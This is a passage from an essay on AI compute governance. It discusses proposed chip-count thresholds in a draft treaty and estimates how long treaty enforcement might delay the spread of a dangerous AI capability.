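Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might not work at all. This is plausible given the table of thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 32,000 chips to eight would extend a rule from a few companies to many ordinary businesses. If one gaming card were enough to train a dangerous model, governments would have to inspect people's homes. Barnett thinks compute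 governance would probably be infeasible by then.

Controlling chips for more than a few years would also require governments to restrict research into more efficient AI, because that research would otherwise make the threshold less effective. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work.

### How much time it would buy

Suppose that every country adopted the draft treaty and enforced it perfectly, so that nobody had more than 16 unregistered H100s. Running them all year would provide about 2 × 10²³ operations, or one 1,500th of a large training run in 2026. The time until a small cluster could match that run is

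log(1,500) / log(r)

where r is again the yearly improvement in efficiency. At Ho's best guess of 10, this is about three years. At 2, it is more than ten years, and at 50, it is less than two. If the treaty also restricted research and slowed the improvement to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes for a world with such a treaty, it would take 18 years. Most of the extra time would come from the limits on research.

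These figures hold only if nobody publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model and no large stock of chips is outside the system. If open-weight developers could still train near the frontier and release their models, they would probably match the capability within three to ten months, and controlling chips would do little to delay its spread after that. A state with 100,000 untracked H100s could do the same training run in about three months.

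Compute governance can therefore delay the spread of a capability but can't prevent it permanently. It is already too late to delay the spread of hacking at GLM-5.3's level. For a dangerous capability that no model has yet, a reasonable central estimate of the delay is about three years, provided that the major chip-owning states cooperate and developers keep the weights secret. That could be long enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine or to extend DNA screening to every supplier, but only if governments start that work when the restrictions begin.
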